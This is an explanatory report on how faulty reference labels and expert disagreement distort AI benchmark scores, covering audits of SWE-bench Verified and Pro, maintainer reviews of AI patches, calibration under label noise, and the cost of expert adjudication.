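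All 82 faulty problems had passed the 2024 screening, so none of the three developers had rated the problems' issues or tests 2 or higher. One likely reason is that the developers had the original fix in front of them. To see that a test was too strict, they had to imagine a different correct fix. By 2026, AI models had produced many such fixes, and the auditors could see correct fixes failing the tests.

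### Checks of SWE-bench Pro

After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own opinions before seeing the AI analysis, and identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

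The engineers chose tests that checked too little as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the first filter had passed, so these figures exclude any faults in those tasks.

Other researchers reached different totals. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper about training coding agents, excluded 112 tasks based on an independent public audit by a researcher named Kim, mostly because their specifications were unclear. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) went further and repaired the benchmark for Scale AI, with 23 engineers deciding every flag from the final round of audits.

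| Who checked | What counts as a fault | Tasks | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's audit, in *One to More, More to One* | Evidence that the task is unclear or its reference fix fails | 112 | 15% |
| OpenAI, AI agents and a researcher | The task is broken | 200 | 27% |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | The task is broken | 249 | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, two AI judges | The tests would reject some reasonable fix | 258 | 35% |
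| Dan and colleagues | The team repaired or removed the task | 480 | 66% |

The 66% looks much worse than the other figures mainly because it includes repairs to the grading software. Those repairs account for 247 of the 480 tasks, and many involved narrowing the set of tests that ran. In 156 tasks, or 21% of all tasks, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions omitted or contradicted. This figure is the closest match to what Aggarwal and Hu measured, though Dan and colleagues counted each task under only one fault.

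The engineers checked the flags from the AI audits and left 45 tasks unchanged because the flags were wrong. More than half of these mistaken flags were for instructions that supposedly gave away the solution.

Dan and colleagues also used a stricter check than asking another engineer to approve a repair. A second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix wrote a solution from the new instructions alone, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed the hidden tests. One repair of this kind was to a task in which the software had to report the name of an app. The instructions led two AI systems to answer "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", so the team added a sentence saying to remove the ending.

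This engineer does the same job as a GPQA validator, but a program decides whether the answer matches, so a persuasive explanation can't change the result. The check still shows only that one engineer understood the instructions as intended, and another competent engineer might read them differently.

### Would a maintainer merge it?

A change can pass fair tests and still not be good enough to merge. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on a review of AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects judged 296 changes, covering 95 of the 500 problems. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes. According to the counts for each model, 265 of the changes had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be failed changes that the maintainers reviewed as a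 side check.

METR didn't tell the maintainers who had written each change. This matters because reviewers may hold AI-written code to a different standard. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human ones. The blinding wasn't perfect, since AI code can have a recognisable style and a maintainer might remember a change the project had already merged.

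Maintainers can also be inconsistent. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them.

METR used that figure as a baseline. Suppose maintainers approve 68% of the changes that are good enough to merge and none of the others. If a share m of a model's changes is good enough, they will approve 0.68m, so

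m = approval rate / 0.68

A model with a 34% approval rate would therefore get a corrected score of 50%. The models' approval rates were on average 35 percentage points below their test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The correction assumes that maintainers never approve a bad change. If they approved 10% of the inadequate changes, a 34% approval rate would mean that about 41% were good enough, not 50%. The baseline is also imprecise, because it comes from only 47 changes. The true approval rate for such changes could plausibly be from 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected score between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

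The other 32% isn't purely noise either. A project's standards may have changed since it merged the original fix. On average, the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections were probably over small points. Only one maintainer reviewed each change, so the study can't show how often two maintainers would agree about the same code.

The comparison also puts the AI models at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise a pull request after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Newer models may also do better.

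The maintainers recorded why they rejected each change. Some rejected changes had poor style, while others didn't fix the problem or broke other code despite passing every test. Rejections of the second kind concern whether the code works rather than taste, and they show that the tests were too weak. A single approval rate combines both kinds, so the reasons are worth publishing alongside it. Snorkel AI, which builds AI training data, measures the two separately in its Senior SWE-Bench, where GPT-5.4 passed all the tests in 41.1% of its runs but met the additional quality standards in only 16.8%.

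METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes on 27 problems and found valid changes on only one problem. This is hard to reconcile with the 82 faulty problems in OpenAI's audit, since problems with unfair tests should produce a disproportionate share of failed changes. But both findings could be accurate, because the sample was small and not random, and a maintainer may reject a change that works.

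### Labels anchored to a known bug

Many companies now use AI systems to comment on pull requests, and experts also judge whether those comments are right. If a panel judged each comment, the reference labels would depend on the panel's opinion.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) took their reference labels from later events instead. They started from bugs in SWE-bench that users had reported and developers had fixed. They searched each project's history for the pull request that had introduced the faulty lines, and asked AI systems to review it. The reference label is the bug that came to light afterwards, just as a biopsy result can be the reference in a study of scans.

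One such pull request in Django contained a mistake that could crash the software when a developer deleted a database index. An AI reviewer missed the mistake and warned that part of the code might not run on very old versions of Python. The example label for that warning is "noise".

AI judges sorted all the comments into three groups: those that identified the known bug, other valid suggestions, and noise. To check one of the judges, three experts independently sorted 60 comments from a single AI reviewer. Pairs of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of them. If each comment belongs in exactly one group, the two experts who agreed least had an average error rate of at least 26%. However, whether a minor suggestion is valid or noise partly depends on what a developer considers worth reading.

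The anchored question seems easier to judge consistently. Three AI judges graded the same comments from a reviewer based on GPT-5-mini. They credited it with finding 21%, 23% and 26% of the known bugs, but rated 75%, 37% and 96% of its comments as useful, in the same order. Comparing a comment with a description of one bug is much easier than deciding whether the comment would help a developer.

Scoring reviewers on known bugs has a disadvantage, because a pull request can contain other real bugs. If a reviewer finds one of those and misses the known one, the comment counts only as a valid suggestion and adds nothing to the detection score. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8% of the known bugs, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful on average. The detection score can't show how many of those comments described other real bugs and how many were about style.

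The labels also cover only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed, so they omit undiscovered security holes. An AI model had already filtered out bugs that it classified as impossible for a reviewer to catch. Researchers could find some of the missing bugs by checking the other suggestions for real defects. If a comment says that a certain input crashes the program, an engineer can try that input, which would be more reliable than a vote.

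### Finding where a flaw began

Basing a label on a known bug also requires finding the right pull request. Pereira and colleagues used `git blame`, which shows the last change to each line of code, but it can point to the wrong change when a developer has moved code between files.

*VICBench* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. The login library pac4j accepted identity tokens without checking their signatures. A developer wrote the unsafe code in 2016, and somebody moved it to a new file in 2018. Two automated methods traced the flaw back only to the 2018 change, so anyone relying on them would have wrongly concluded that two years of earlier versions were safe.

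Lu and colleagues looked for the code change that first introduced each of 100 publicly known security flaws. One researcher traced all 100 by hand, and an AI agent traced them separately. The researcher and the agent chose the same change in 71 cases. Kappa is also 0.71, because with so many possible changes they would almost never agree by chance.

A second researcher settled the other 29 after examining the code's history, the first researcher's annotations, and the AI agent's reasoning. The final labels for those cases are therefore an arbiter's decisions rather than independent third opinions. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) used a similar procedure to label the information in all 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. Two researchers labelled the text, and a third settled their conflicts after inspecting both sets of labels.

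In *VICBench*, the second researcher didn't review the 71 cases on which the first researcher and the agent agreed, even though both could have stopped at the same wrong change. A security engineer with 16 years of experience later checked 11 of the 100 final labels, chosen at random, and confirmed them all. This supports the labels only weakly, because a perfect result on 11 cases is compatible with an error rate of up to about 24%. On average, a random sample of that size would include only about three of the disputed cases.

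The second researcher could have traced the 29 disputed flaws before looking at either answer, though this would have taken some extra time. For some flaws, an experiment could replace the arbiter. If somebody has published a working attack, researchers can run it on the versions of the software from just before and just after the suspected change. If that change introduced the flaw, the attack should fail on the first version and succeed on the second.

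## What wrong labels do to the scores of people and AI systems

When a reference label is wrong, a person or AI system taking the test can lose a point for a right answer or gain one for a wrong answer. Whether scores end up too low or too high depends mostly on how often the person or system makes the same mistakes as the panel.

### Independent errors

Suppose each item has two possible answers. Let a be the judge's true accuracy and e the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that the judge errs equally often on items with right and wrong labels. The judge matches the label when both are right, on a(1 − e) of the items, or when both are wrong, on (1 − a)e. Therefore

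measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a judge is right 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and 10% of the labels are wrong (e = 0.1), the judge scores 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A judge who is right 80% of the time scores 0.74, so a true gap of 10 points becomes 8. The score equals e + (1 − 2e)a, so every gap between judges is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The better judge still scores higher on average, but a tester needs roughly 60% more items to detect the difference.

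A tester who knows e can undo the damage by subtracting e from the measured score and dividing by 1 − 2e. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a more general version for AI models that grade other models' answers:

true accuracy = (q − α) / (s − α)

Here q is the share of answers the grader accepts, s is its chance of accepting a right answer, and α is its chance of accepting a wrong one. The same algebra applies to a panel's labels, with s = 1 − e and α = e when each question has two possible answers.

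The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of e, and few test makers know e precisely enough to tell 5% from 15%. A measured score of 82% implies a true accuracy of 86% if 5% of the labels are wrong, and 96% if 15% are.

The formula also fails when the judge and the panel find the same items hard. Suppose both get the easy half of the items right, and each errs independently on 20% of the other half. The judge's true accuracy is still 90% and 10% of the labels are still wrong, but the measured score is 84%, which the formula adjusts to 92.5%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns of a similar bias in content moderation, where labelling errors may be more common on the riskiest or most widely seen posts.

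### Shared misconceptions

Let c be the share of items on which the judge and the label are both wrong. They differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so for any two-answer test

measured accuracy = a − e + 2c

If the errors are independent, c is 0.01 in the first example, and the score is again 0.82. If the judge errs only on items the panel also got wrong, c is 0.1 and the judge scores 100%. A second judge who makes no mistakes scores only 90% against the same labels, so the worse judge ranks first. In general, a judge's score is too high whenever the judge repeats more than half of the panel's errors.

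Human experts and AI models tend to find the same cases hard. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to diagnose skin lesions from magnified photographs. All the networks misclassified the same 823 images, whereas chance would have produced at most about three such images. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 hard images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis on 29.6% of the hard images and 66.2% of the others.

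Wrong labels probably don't explain this, because tissue examinations had confirmed the labels of 245 of the 254 hard images whose label source the researchers could trace. Blurred photographs explain part of it. The dermatologists reached a majority diagnosis on 58 of the hard images that showed melanoma, and in 18 of those the majority diagnosed an ordinary mole. If their vote had been the reference label, any AI model that also answered "mole" on one of those 18 images would have been marked correct despite missing a melanoma.

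A model can also learn a panel's mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 documents sorted by type, whose makers had never specified the boundaries between categories. As a result, the same labelling errors appear in both the training and test data. Models trained on the collection learn these errors and repeat them with high confidence. This raises their scores and hides the errors from software that looks for labels to which a model assigns low probability.

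### How label errors distort confidence

Imagine an overseer who judges 1,000 two-answer items. She is certain about 600 of them and always right on those. On the other 400 she says she is 60% sure, and she is right 60% of the time. Her confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't look that way if 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of her answers:

| Stated confidence | Items | Truly right | Appears right |
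|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 600 | 100% | 90% |
| 60% sure | 400 | 60% | 58% |

Wrong labels make a well-calibrated person look overconfident, mainly when she is certain. Her certain answers are always right, so wrong labels can only cause some of them to be marked wrong. Wrong labels barely affect the score on her hesitant answers, because some of her mistakes are marked right while some of her correct answers are marked wrong.

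The faulty labels also make her confidence seem less informative than it is. A common measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. At 50%, confidence is no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Her true value is 86%, but the faulty labels reduce it to 72% because 60 correct answers she was certain of are marked wrong.

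This matters for scalable oversight because a developer may want to accept an overseer's verdict on an AI system's work only when the overseer is certain, and send everything else to a specialist. In this example that rule would never let a mistake through, but on the test it appears to fail one time in ten. The developer might then abandon a sound rule, or train the overseer to doubt correct judgments.

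The opposite error is more dangerous. If she were wrong on 60 of the 600 verdicts she was certain about and the panel made the same mistakes, all 600 would be scored as correct. The developer would then trust her most on work where her confidence is misplaced.

Wrong labels also limit how strong a claim about confidence can be. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a tester can't show that an overseer's certain verdicts fail less than once in 100. Rechecking the labels on the 60 confident verdicts that didn't match would help a great deal, but the tester should also recheck some that did match, because the overseer and the label could both be wrong.

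### Three ways to handle disputed items

When a panel splits, the test's makers can keep the majority answer, drop the item, or use the split itself as the label (for example, "three of five experts said yes"). Dropping the item can reverse the result of a confidence test, even though it seems cautious.

Suppose experts agree on 60 of 100 items and split on 40. An overseer says he is 90% sure of every answer. He is right on 95% of the clear items and 60% of the disputed ones, or 81% overall, so he is overconfident. If the test's makers drop the disputed items, he scores 95% and looks slightly underconfident. If they keep the majority answer, and it is right on 70% of the disputed items, he scores about 79%, which at least reveals the overconfidence. Recording how the experts' answers were split shows the problem most directly, because his confidence stays at 90% even when the experts are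 divided three to two.

Panels can disagree on a large share of cases. In *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), Rikhye and colleagues sorted skin cases by how well a panel of three dermatologists agreed. In one dataset, the panel disagreed completely on 40.7% of cases. Dermatologists' top three diagnoses included the reference diagnosis in 91.5% of unanimous cases, but in only 61.6% of cases with complete disagreement. Doubtful labels may explain part of that drop, but a test that excluded these cases would not measure performance on about two-fifths of the dataset.

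Items that experts disagree on are less useful for ranking skill. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a coin toss. If 60% of experts favour one answer to a yes-or-no question, another expert will match the majority about 60% of the time, and a coin will match it 50% of the time. The gap is so small that a novice's score can look like an expert's.

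Elangovan and colleagues tested Gemini 3 and three radiologists on 500 chest X-rays that five other radiologists had labelled. One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes. When the five who labelled the X-rays agreed, the three radiologists matched them 98% of the time and Gemini 3 matched them 72% of the time. When the five split three to two, the figures were 67% and 62%. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement. They also treat an arbiter's decision as one more opinion, since another arbiter might have decided differently.

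The knee X-rays from the arthritis study show how much the handling of disputed items can matter. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students classify the 50 images with and without an AI assistant. Against the labels from a public repository, the assistant raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. The radiologist panel had graded 23 images as doubtful. Without those images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Counting all 23 as healthy, or all 23 as arthritic, also gave no significant gain.

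The choice of label even determined which mistakes the students seemed to make, though their answers were the same in both analyses. Most cases of wrongly trusting the assistant were false alarms if the doubtful images counted as healthy, but all were missed disease if those images counted as arthritic. The panel's initial agreement was low, so the study doesn't show that the panel's labels were better than the repository's.

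### A single answer or a spread of opinion

The best argument for a single-answer label is that some questions have only one correct answer, no matter how many experts miss it. In the genetics question from the Delphi example, only one of the five biologists first gave the correct answer, 3/32. A label based on the spread of their first answers would give 3/32 a weight of 20%. An overseer who solved the problem and was certain of 3/32 would then score worse than one who guessed how biologists would vote. A majority label would also be wrong, but someone could correct it with a proof.

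A single answer can present a divided opinion as a fact. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that agreement by two of three experts conveys something different from agreement by all three, and that common performance measures can be extended to use such proportions. The majority answer can also depend on who is on the panel. If 60% of all qualified experts favour one of two answers, a randomly drawn panel of five will still choose the less popular answer 32% of the time.

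Majority labels cause particular trouble for tests of confidence. If experts split 60 to 40 on many items and a model gives the majority answer each time with 60% confidence, its confidence matches expert opinion exactly. But every answer is scored as correct, so the model looks underconfident by 40 percentage points. For this reason, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* that confidence should not be tested against the majority answer when people inherently disagree. They propose measures that compare a model's probabilities with the full distribution of human answers.

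However, measuring a spread takes many experts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated how many people a group of AI judges could stand in for. In one setting, the median estimate was 6.5 people with all 100 human labels per item, but 4.3 with only five. An error in the estimated spread affects every model's score, so testing more models doesn't average it out.

The choice should therefore depend on what the experts disagree about:

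| Item | Suitable label |
|---|---|
| A calculation, a reproducible bug or a lesion with a biopsy | One answer, taken from the check and not from the vote |
| A factual question that nobody can yet settle | The spread, used to test whether confidence falls, with no mark for right or wrong |
| Whether to merge working code, or which proposal is more promising | The spread, or one answer under a standard that the test's makers have stated |
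| A question with a missing assumption | None until somebody repairs the wording |

Opinions in the third row can differ without anyone being wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) makes the same point about hate speech, where the "true" label may depend on who assigns it. For the second row, test makers can publish disputed items separately, as Zhai and colleagues did with the 689 items they could not settle in Humanity's Last Exam.

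### The same answers against different labels

Two recent studies kept the answers fixed and changed only the labels. Cecil and Freedman did this with their search for factual errors in chatbots' medical answers. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really contain an error according to the labels, and recall is the share of those errors that somebody flagged. The first two rows use adjudicators' rulings on the doubtful passages, while the last uses only passages on which the first reviewers all agreed:

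| Source of the labels | First reviewers' precision | GPT-5's precision | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With medical experts' rulings | 87% | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' rulings | 75% | 90% | 80% |
| First reviewers alone | 100% by definition | 2% | 83% |

Replacing medical experts with fact-checkers as adjudicators lowered the human reviewers' precision by 12 points but did not change GPT-5's. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the reviewers' comments may have swayed the medical experts more, since the fact-checkers had to look for outside evidence. Without any adjudication, GPT-5 would have appeared to raise about 49 false alarms for every real error. The adjudicators found that most of these apparent false alarms were passages the first reviewers had wrongly accepted.

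The 90% is probably too high. GPT-5's flags helped determine which passages the adjudicators examined, and they could see its comments when they made their final decisions. When Cecil and Freedman scored new runs whose flags no adjudicator had reviewed, precision and recall both fell.

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether AI models can tell if a proposed machine-learning experiment is sound. They extracted the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major conference, and removed the results. One set of labels came from the conference's reviewers, who had read the full papers. For 327 proposals, a researcher who saw only the plan supplied a second label. The table gives averages for 12 models:

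| | Conference labels | Expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals that models approved | 65.3% | 64.8% |
| Sound proposals that models approved | 83.5% | 91.1% |
| Improvement from a stricter prompt | 1.5 points | 7.6 points |

The main finding, that models approve far too many unsound proposals, holds under both sets of labels, but more detailed conclusions depend on which set is used. The last row uses macro F1, which gives sound and unsound proposals equal weight. On that score, a developer deciding whether to adopt the stricter prompt would see almost no benefit with one set of labels and a clear benefit with the other. The best model under the ordinary prompt also changes, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5.4.

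The published scores imply that the reviewers' and experts' labels agree on 260 of the 327 proposals. In 50 of the other 67, the reviewers considered the work sound and the expert did not. Good results may have made the reviewers more lenient, or the full papers may have included details missing from the extracted plans. The experts rejected more proposals, which helps explain why a prompt that makes models reject more matches their labels better. Only one expert judged each proposal, so the experts' labels are individual opinions too.

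### When the AI system is better than the panel

As a judge improves, a growing share of its apparent mistakes are really the panel's. With independent errors on two-answer items, the share of mismatches in which the judge is right is

ae / (ae + (1 − a)(1 − e))

With 10% wrong labels, this gives:

| Judge's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Mismatches in which the judge is right |
|---|---|---|
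| 70% | 66% | 21% |
| 90% | 82% | 50% |
| 95% | 86% | 68% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found something similar in benchmarks of difficult images. For the five most accurate models it tested, 42% to 48% of apparent errors were on images that an audit or two AI judges had flagged as mislabelled. On a sample from one of these benchmarks, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0% when the scorers accepted corrected answers as well as the original labels, a change that could only raise scores.

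A high score alone can't establish that an AI system is better than the panel. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that AI models came closer to the reference grades for French essays than human raters did, but it warns against calling this superhuman. If a reference grade combines many raters' grades, a system can predict it more accurately than any one rater without being better at judging essays.

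Rejection of the same label by several models is only weak evidence that the label is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models were both wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 27% by chance. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) used disagreement between models and the answer key to choose questions for review. Of three GPQA diamond questions that its researchers checked by hand, only one had independent evidence that the key was wrong. Agreement among repeated attempts by one model is no more reliable. On one physics problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128 four times, but each time it added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the factors.

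That example comes from *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists examined 308 apparent model errors on six benchmarks. They blamed the question or its key for 194, the grading for 95 and the model for only 19. Some of these rulings are beyond dispute. For example, one grader rejected P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, but the two are equal, as multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 shows.

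The corrected scores are harder to interpret. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on all 202 questions and 78.7% on the 116 that remained after the physicists excluded 86 as defective. It earned credit for about 95 questions before the exclusion and 91 after, so its score rose because the total shrank. The physicists had reviewed only questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's attempts in earlier runs. Removing the 86 questions is right if they are truly defective, but the score would have risen in the same way if the physicists had mistakenly judged sound questions defective.

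Their work on another benchmark, CritPt, provides better evidence. Its official answers are private, so the physicists derived their own for 56 of its 70 problems. With the problems' original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol matched the physicists' answers in 82.6% of attempts, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. A match between a model and a physicist is persuasive if the physicist finished the derivation before seeing the model's answer.

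The best evidence is an outside check, such as a biopsy or a proof, and the next best is a specific objection that the panel can verify. When only opinion is available, new experts should see the panel's answer and the AI system's answer with the reasons for each, in random order and without knowing which is which. The tester should include some items on which the AI system is known to be wrong, to measure how often a fluent argument persuades the experts anyway, and some on which it matched the panel.

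## What adjudication costs and how to spend less

Nearly every way of improving a reference label takes more expert time, so the budget limits how thoroughly a project can check its answer key.

GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, not counting Rein's salary, and the experts earned nearly $100 an hour on average. By rough planning figures, each question took 30 minutes to write, two experts spent 15 minutes each checking it, and three non-experts spent 20 minutes each attempting it. That adds up to two hours, or about $200 per question, though the non-experts actually spent longer than 20 minutes.

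Only a quarter of those two hours went into checking the keyed answer, while half went into showing that the question was hard. Filtering then raised the cost of each usable question. $120,000 works out to $268 per question for the 448 in the main version and $606 per question for the 198 in the diamond set.

The best-known expense for Humanity's Last Exam is its prize pool, which Epoch AI puts at $500,000. That is $200 for each of the 2,500 final questions, but the prizes were for writing questions, not checking them. Checking all 13,000 candidate questions once, at five minutes each and $100 an hour, would have cost about $108,000, less than a quarter of the prize money.

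### Time and pay

The time a check takes depends on how much the expert still has to decide. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one expert scored the quality of 1,962 programs in 14 hours, or about 25 seconds each, because tests had already shown which programs worked. Two experts scored a 10% sample and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.967). However, the scoring materials listed the flaws that an AI model had been told to introduce, which probably made agreement easier.

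Judging a whole programming problem takes longer. In *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five experienced competitive programmers reviewed 113 AI-generated problems, spending 10 to 20 minutes on each problem and more than 30 hours in total. At that pace, they had time for only one reading of each problem, so the 92.3% agreement among the five must come from less overlap in what they reviewed or from much quicker readings.

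Professional work takes even longer to grade. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on realistic tasks from many occupations, experts took over an hour to make each comparison between pieces of work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives the average as 109 minutes, which is 27% of the 404 minutes an expert took to do the task.

Hourly pay also varies widely. *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching for text and images, paid its student annotators about $7 an hour. *LexPilot* (2026) paid two people with master's degrees in law $15 an hour to review 800 legal consultations in Chinese. Each spent 15 hours, or just over a minute per consultation, so the whole review cost $450. The doctoral students who checked AI-written research reports for *DeepFact* (2026) earned about $30 an hour for more than 400 hours of work, or at least $12,000 in total.

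American professionals can cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. On December 4, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed typical rates for work in law, medicine and finance from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are advertised rates for different kinds of tasks, so they don't show what a panel of a given quality costs.

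### When money is not the limit

Higher pay does not always attract suitable experts. Rein points out that the people who know most about a subject usually already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income, so a project has to rely partly on their interest in the work.

If a test needs 900 hours from specialists in a narrow field, and eight of them can each spare four hours a week, the work will take about 28 weeks. Doubling their pay might persuade some of them to work longer, but it won't increase the number of specialists. Fatigue also limits the pace. In *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to find the contradictions between two reviews of a scientific paper. The organisers capped their work at six hours a day, so each annotator could check 9 to 12 pairs of reviews a day.

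Less senior experts are sometimes the better choice. In pilot checks for *DeepFact*, professors and other senior researchers often paid less attention to fine details than doctoral students did. The project therefore recruited students who had published in the field and had them check reports on their own research questions. It paid them only if they passed a hidden test with known answers.

### A budget for 500 items

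Consider a project that needs reference labels for 500 yes-or-no items and pays experts $100 an hour. If three experts each spend 30 minutes on every item, working separately, the readings cost

500 × 3 × 0.5 × $100 = $75,000

Discussing an item for 20 minutes takes an hour of paid time, because all three experts attend. Discussing every item therefore adds $50,000. If the experts disagree on 30% of the items and discuss only those 150, the discussions add $15,000.

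| Procedure | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings, with a third only when they differ | 550 | $55,000 |
| Three readings and a majority vote | 750 | $75,000 |
| Three readings, discussing only disputed items | 900 | $90,000 |
| The same, plus a new expert on the undisputed items | 1,075 | $107,500 |
| Three readings, discussing every item | 1,250 | $125,000 |

The cheapest procedure is to have a third expert read an item only when the first two disagree. It gives the same labels as a three-person vote, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. If three experts would split on 30% of yes-or-no items, any two of them would differ on 20% on average, so the third has to read only 100 of the 500 items. This saves $20,000, but the project doesn't find out which 50 other items the third expert would have labeled differently from the first two.

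Discussing only the disputed items saves $35,000 compared with discussing every item. But the project loses the chance to catch errors that all three experts share, which are among the 350 items they agreed on. If 5% of those labels are wrong, about 18 errors will go into the answer key without discussion.

A full discussion might not find many of these shared errors either, because nobody on the panel has a reason to object. A fourth expert with different training could catch some of them by reading the 350 items independently. That would cost $17,500, half of what the project saved, and settling the new disagreements would cost extra.

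The hourly rate and the reading time affect the cost more than the choice of procedure does. The 900 hours for the middle option would cost $27,000 at $30 an hour and $360,000 at $400 an hour. If each reading took eight hours, as it might for a FrontierMath problem, the three sets of readings alone would take 12,000 hours and cost $1.2 million at $100 an hour.

### Predicting where experts will disagree

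A project can save more if it knows in advance which items need several opinions. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to predict which retinal photographs doctors would disagree about when grading diabetic eye disease. Their best model ranked a photograph with high disagreement above one with low disagreement 78.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

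Raghu and colleagues compared two approaches. One trains a model to predict the diagnosis and treats an uncertain prediction as a sign that doctors will disagree. The other trains the model on the disagreement itself, and it did slightly better, 78.1% against 76.6%. The researchers explain that doctors may know things that the photograph doesn't show, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have identical photographs, but their histories make it obvious that one is ill and the other healthy. Doctors will agree about both patients. A model that predicts the diagnosis from the photographs alone will be uncertain about both, and the first approach will wrongly treat that as a sign of disagreement. A model trained on disagreement can learn that doctors agree about such cases.

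How much a score of 78% helps depends on the budget. Suppose experts would disagree on 20% of the items, and the project can afford extra opinions on 30%. If the model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for the items experts would disagree on and the items they would agree on, choosing the highest-scoring items would find about 62% of the disagreements, compared with 30% for choosing at random. In HealthBench, where physicians graded AI replies, a model could rank their disagreements correctly only 58% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 38%. A project should therefore test such a model on a pilot set before relying on it.

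### Using AI models' answers to find bad items

Once many AI models have taken a test, their results can show which questions may be flawed. Models that do well on the rest of the test should usually do better on a sound question than models that do badly. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, looked for questions that broke this pattern. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where the method worked best, they found flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%).

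Finding the flaws can change how models rank. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, an earlier revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third from last to second.

However, Truong and colleagues found that none of their statistics caught every flawed question, and the number of new flaws falls quickly as reviewers work down the list. They recommend using results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organisations, because similar models tend to make similar mistakes. A new test won't have that many results. Like the statistical audit of GPQA, the method also misses errors in the answer key when strong models give the same wrong answer.

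Another approach is to have several AI models label every item and send the most doubtful ones to people. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used this approach to estimate how much of $126 billion in grants to US universities was for research. A rule-based program and three language models labelled 121,070 short descriptions of what the grants were for. Three people independently read a sample of 651 descriptions, disagreed on 152, and settled those together.

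Koomullil then simulated a limited review budget using the finished human labels. His method favoured descriptions that covered a lot of money and whose predicted label was likely to be wrong. With 100 labels, the typical error in the estimated total was 42% smaller than when he chose descriptions by money alone. When he used a single reader's labels or a majority vote as the reference, the improvement was only 9% to 36%. He counted each label as one unit of the budget, even though it took three readings and sometimes a discussion, so the 42% is a gain in precision per label rather than a saving in expert hours.

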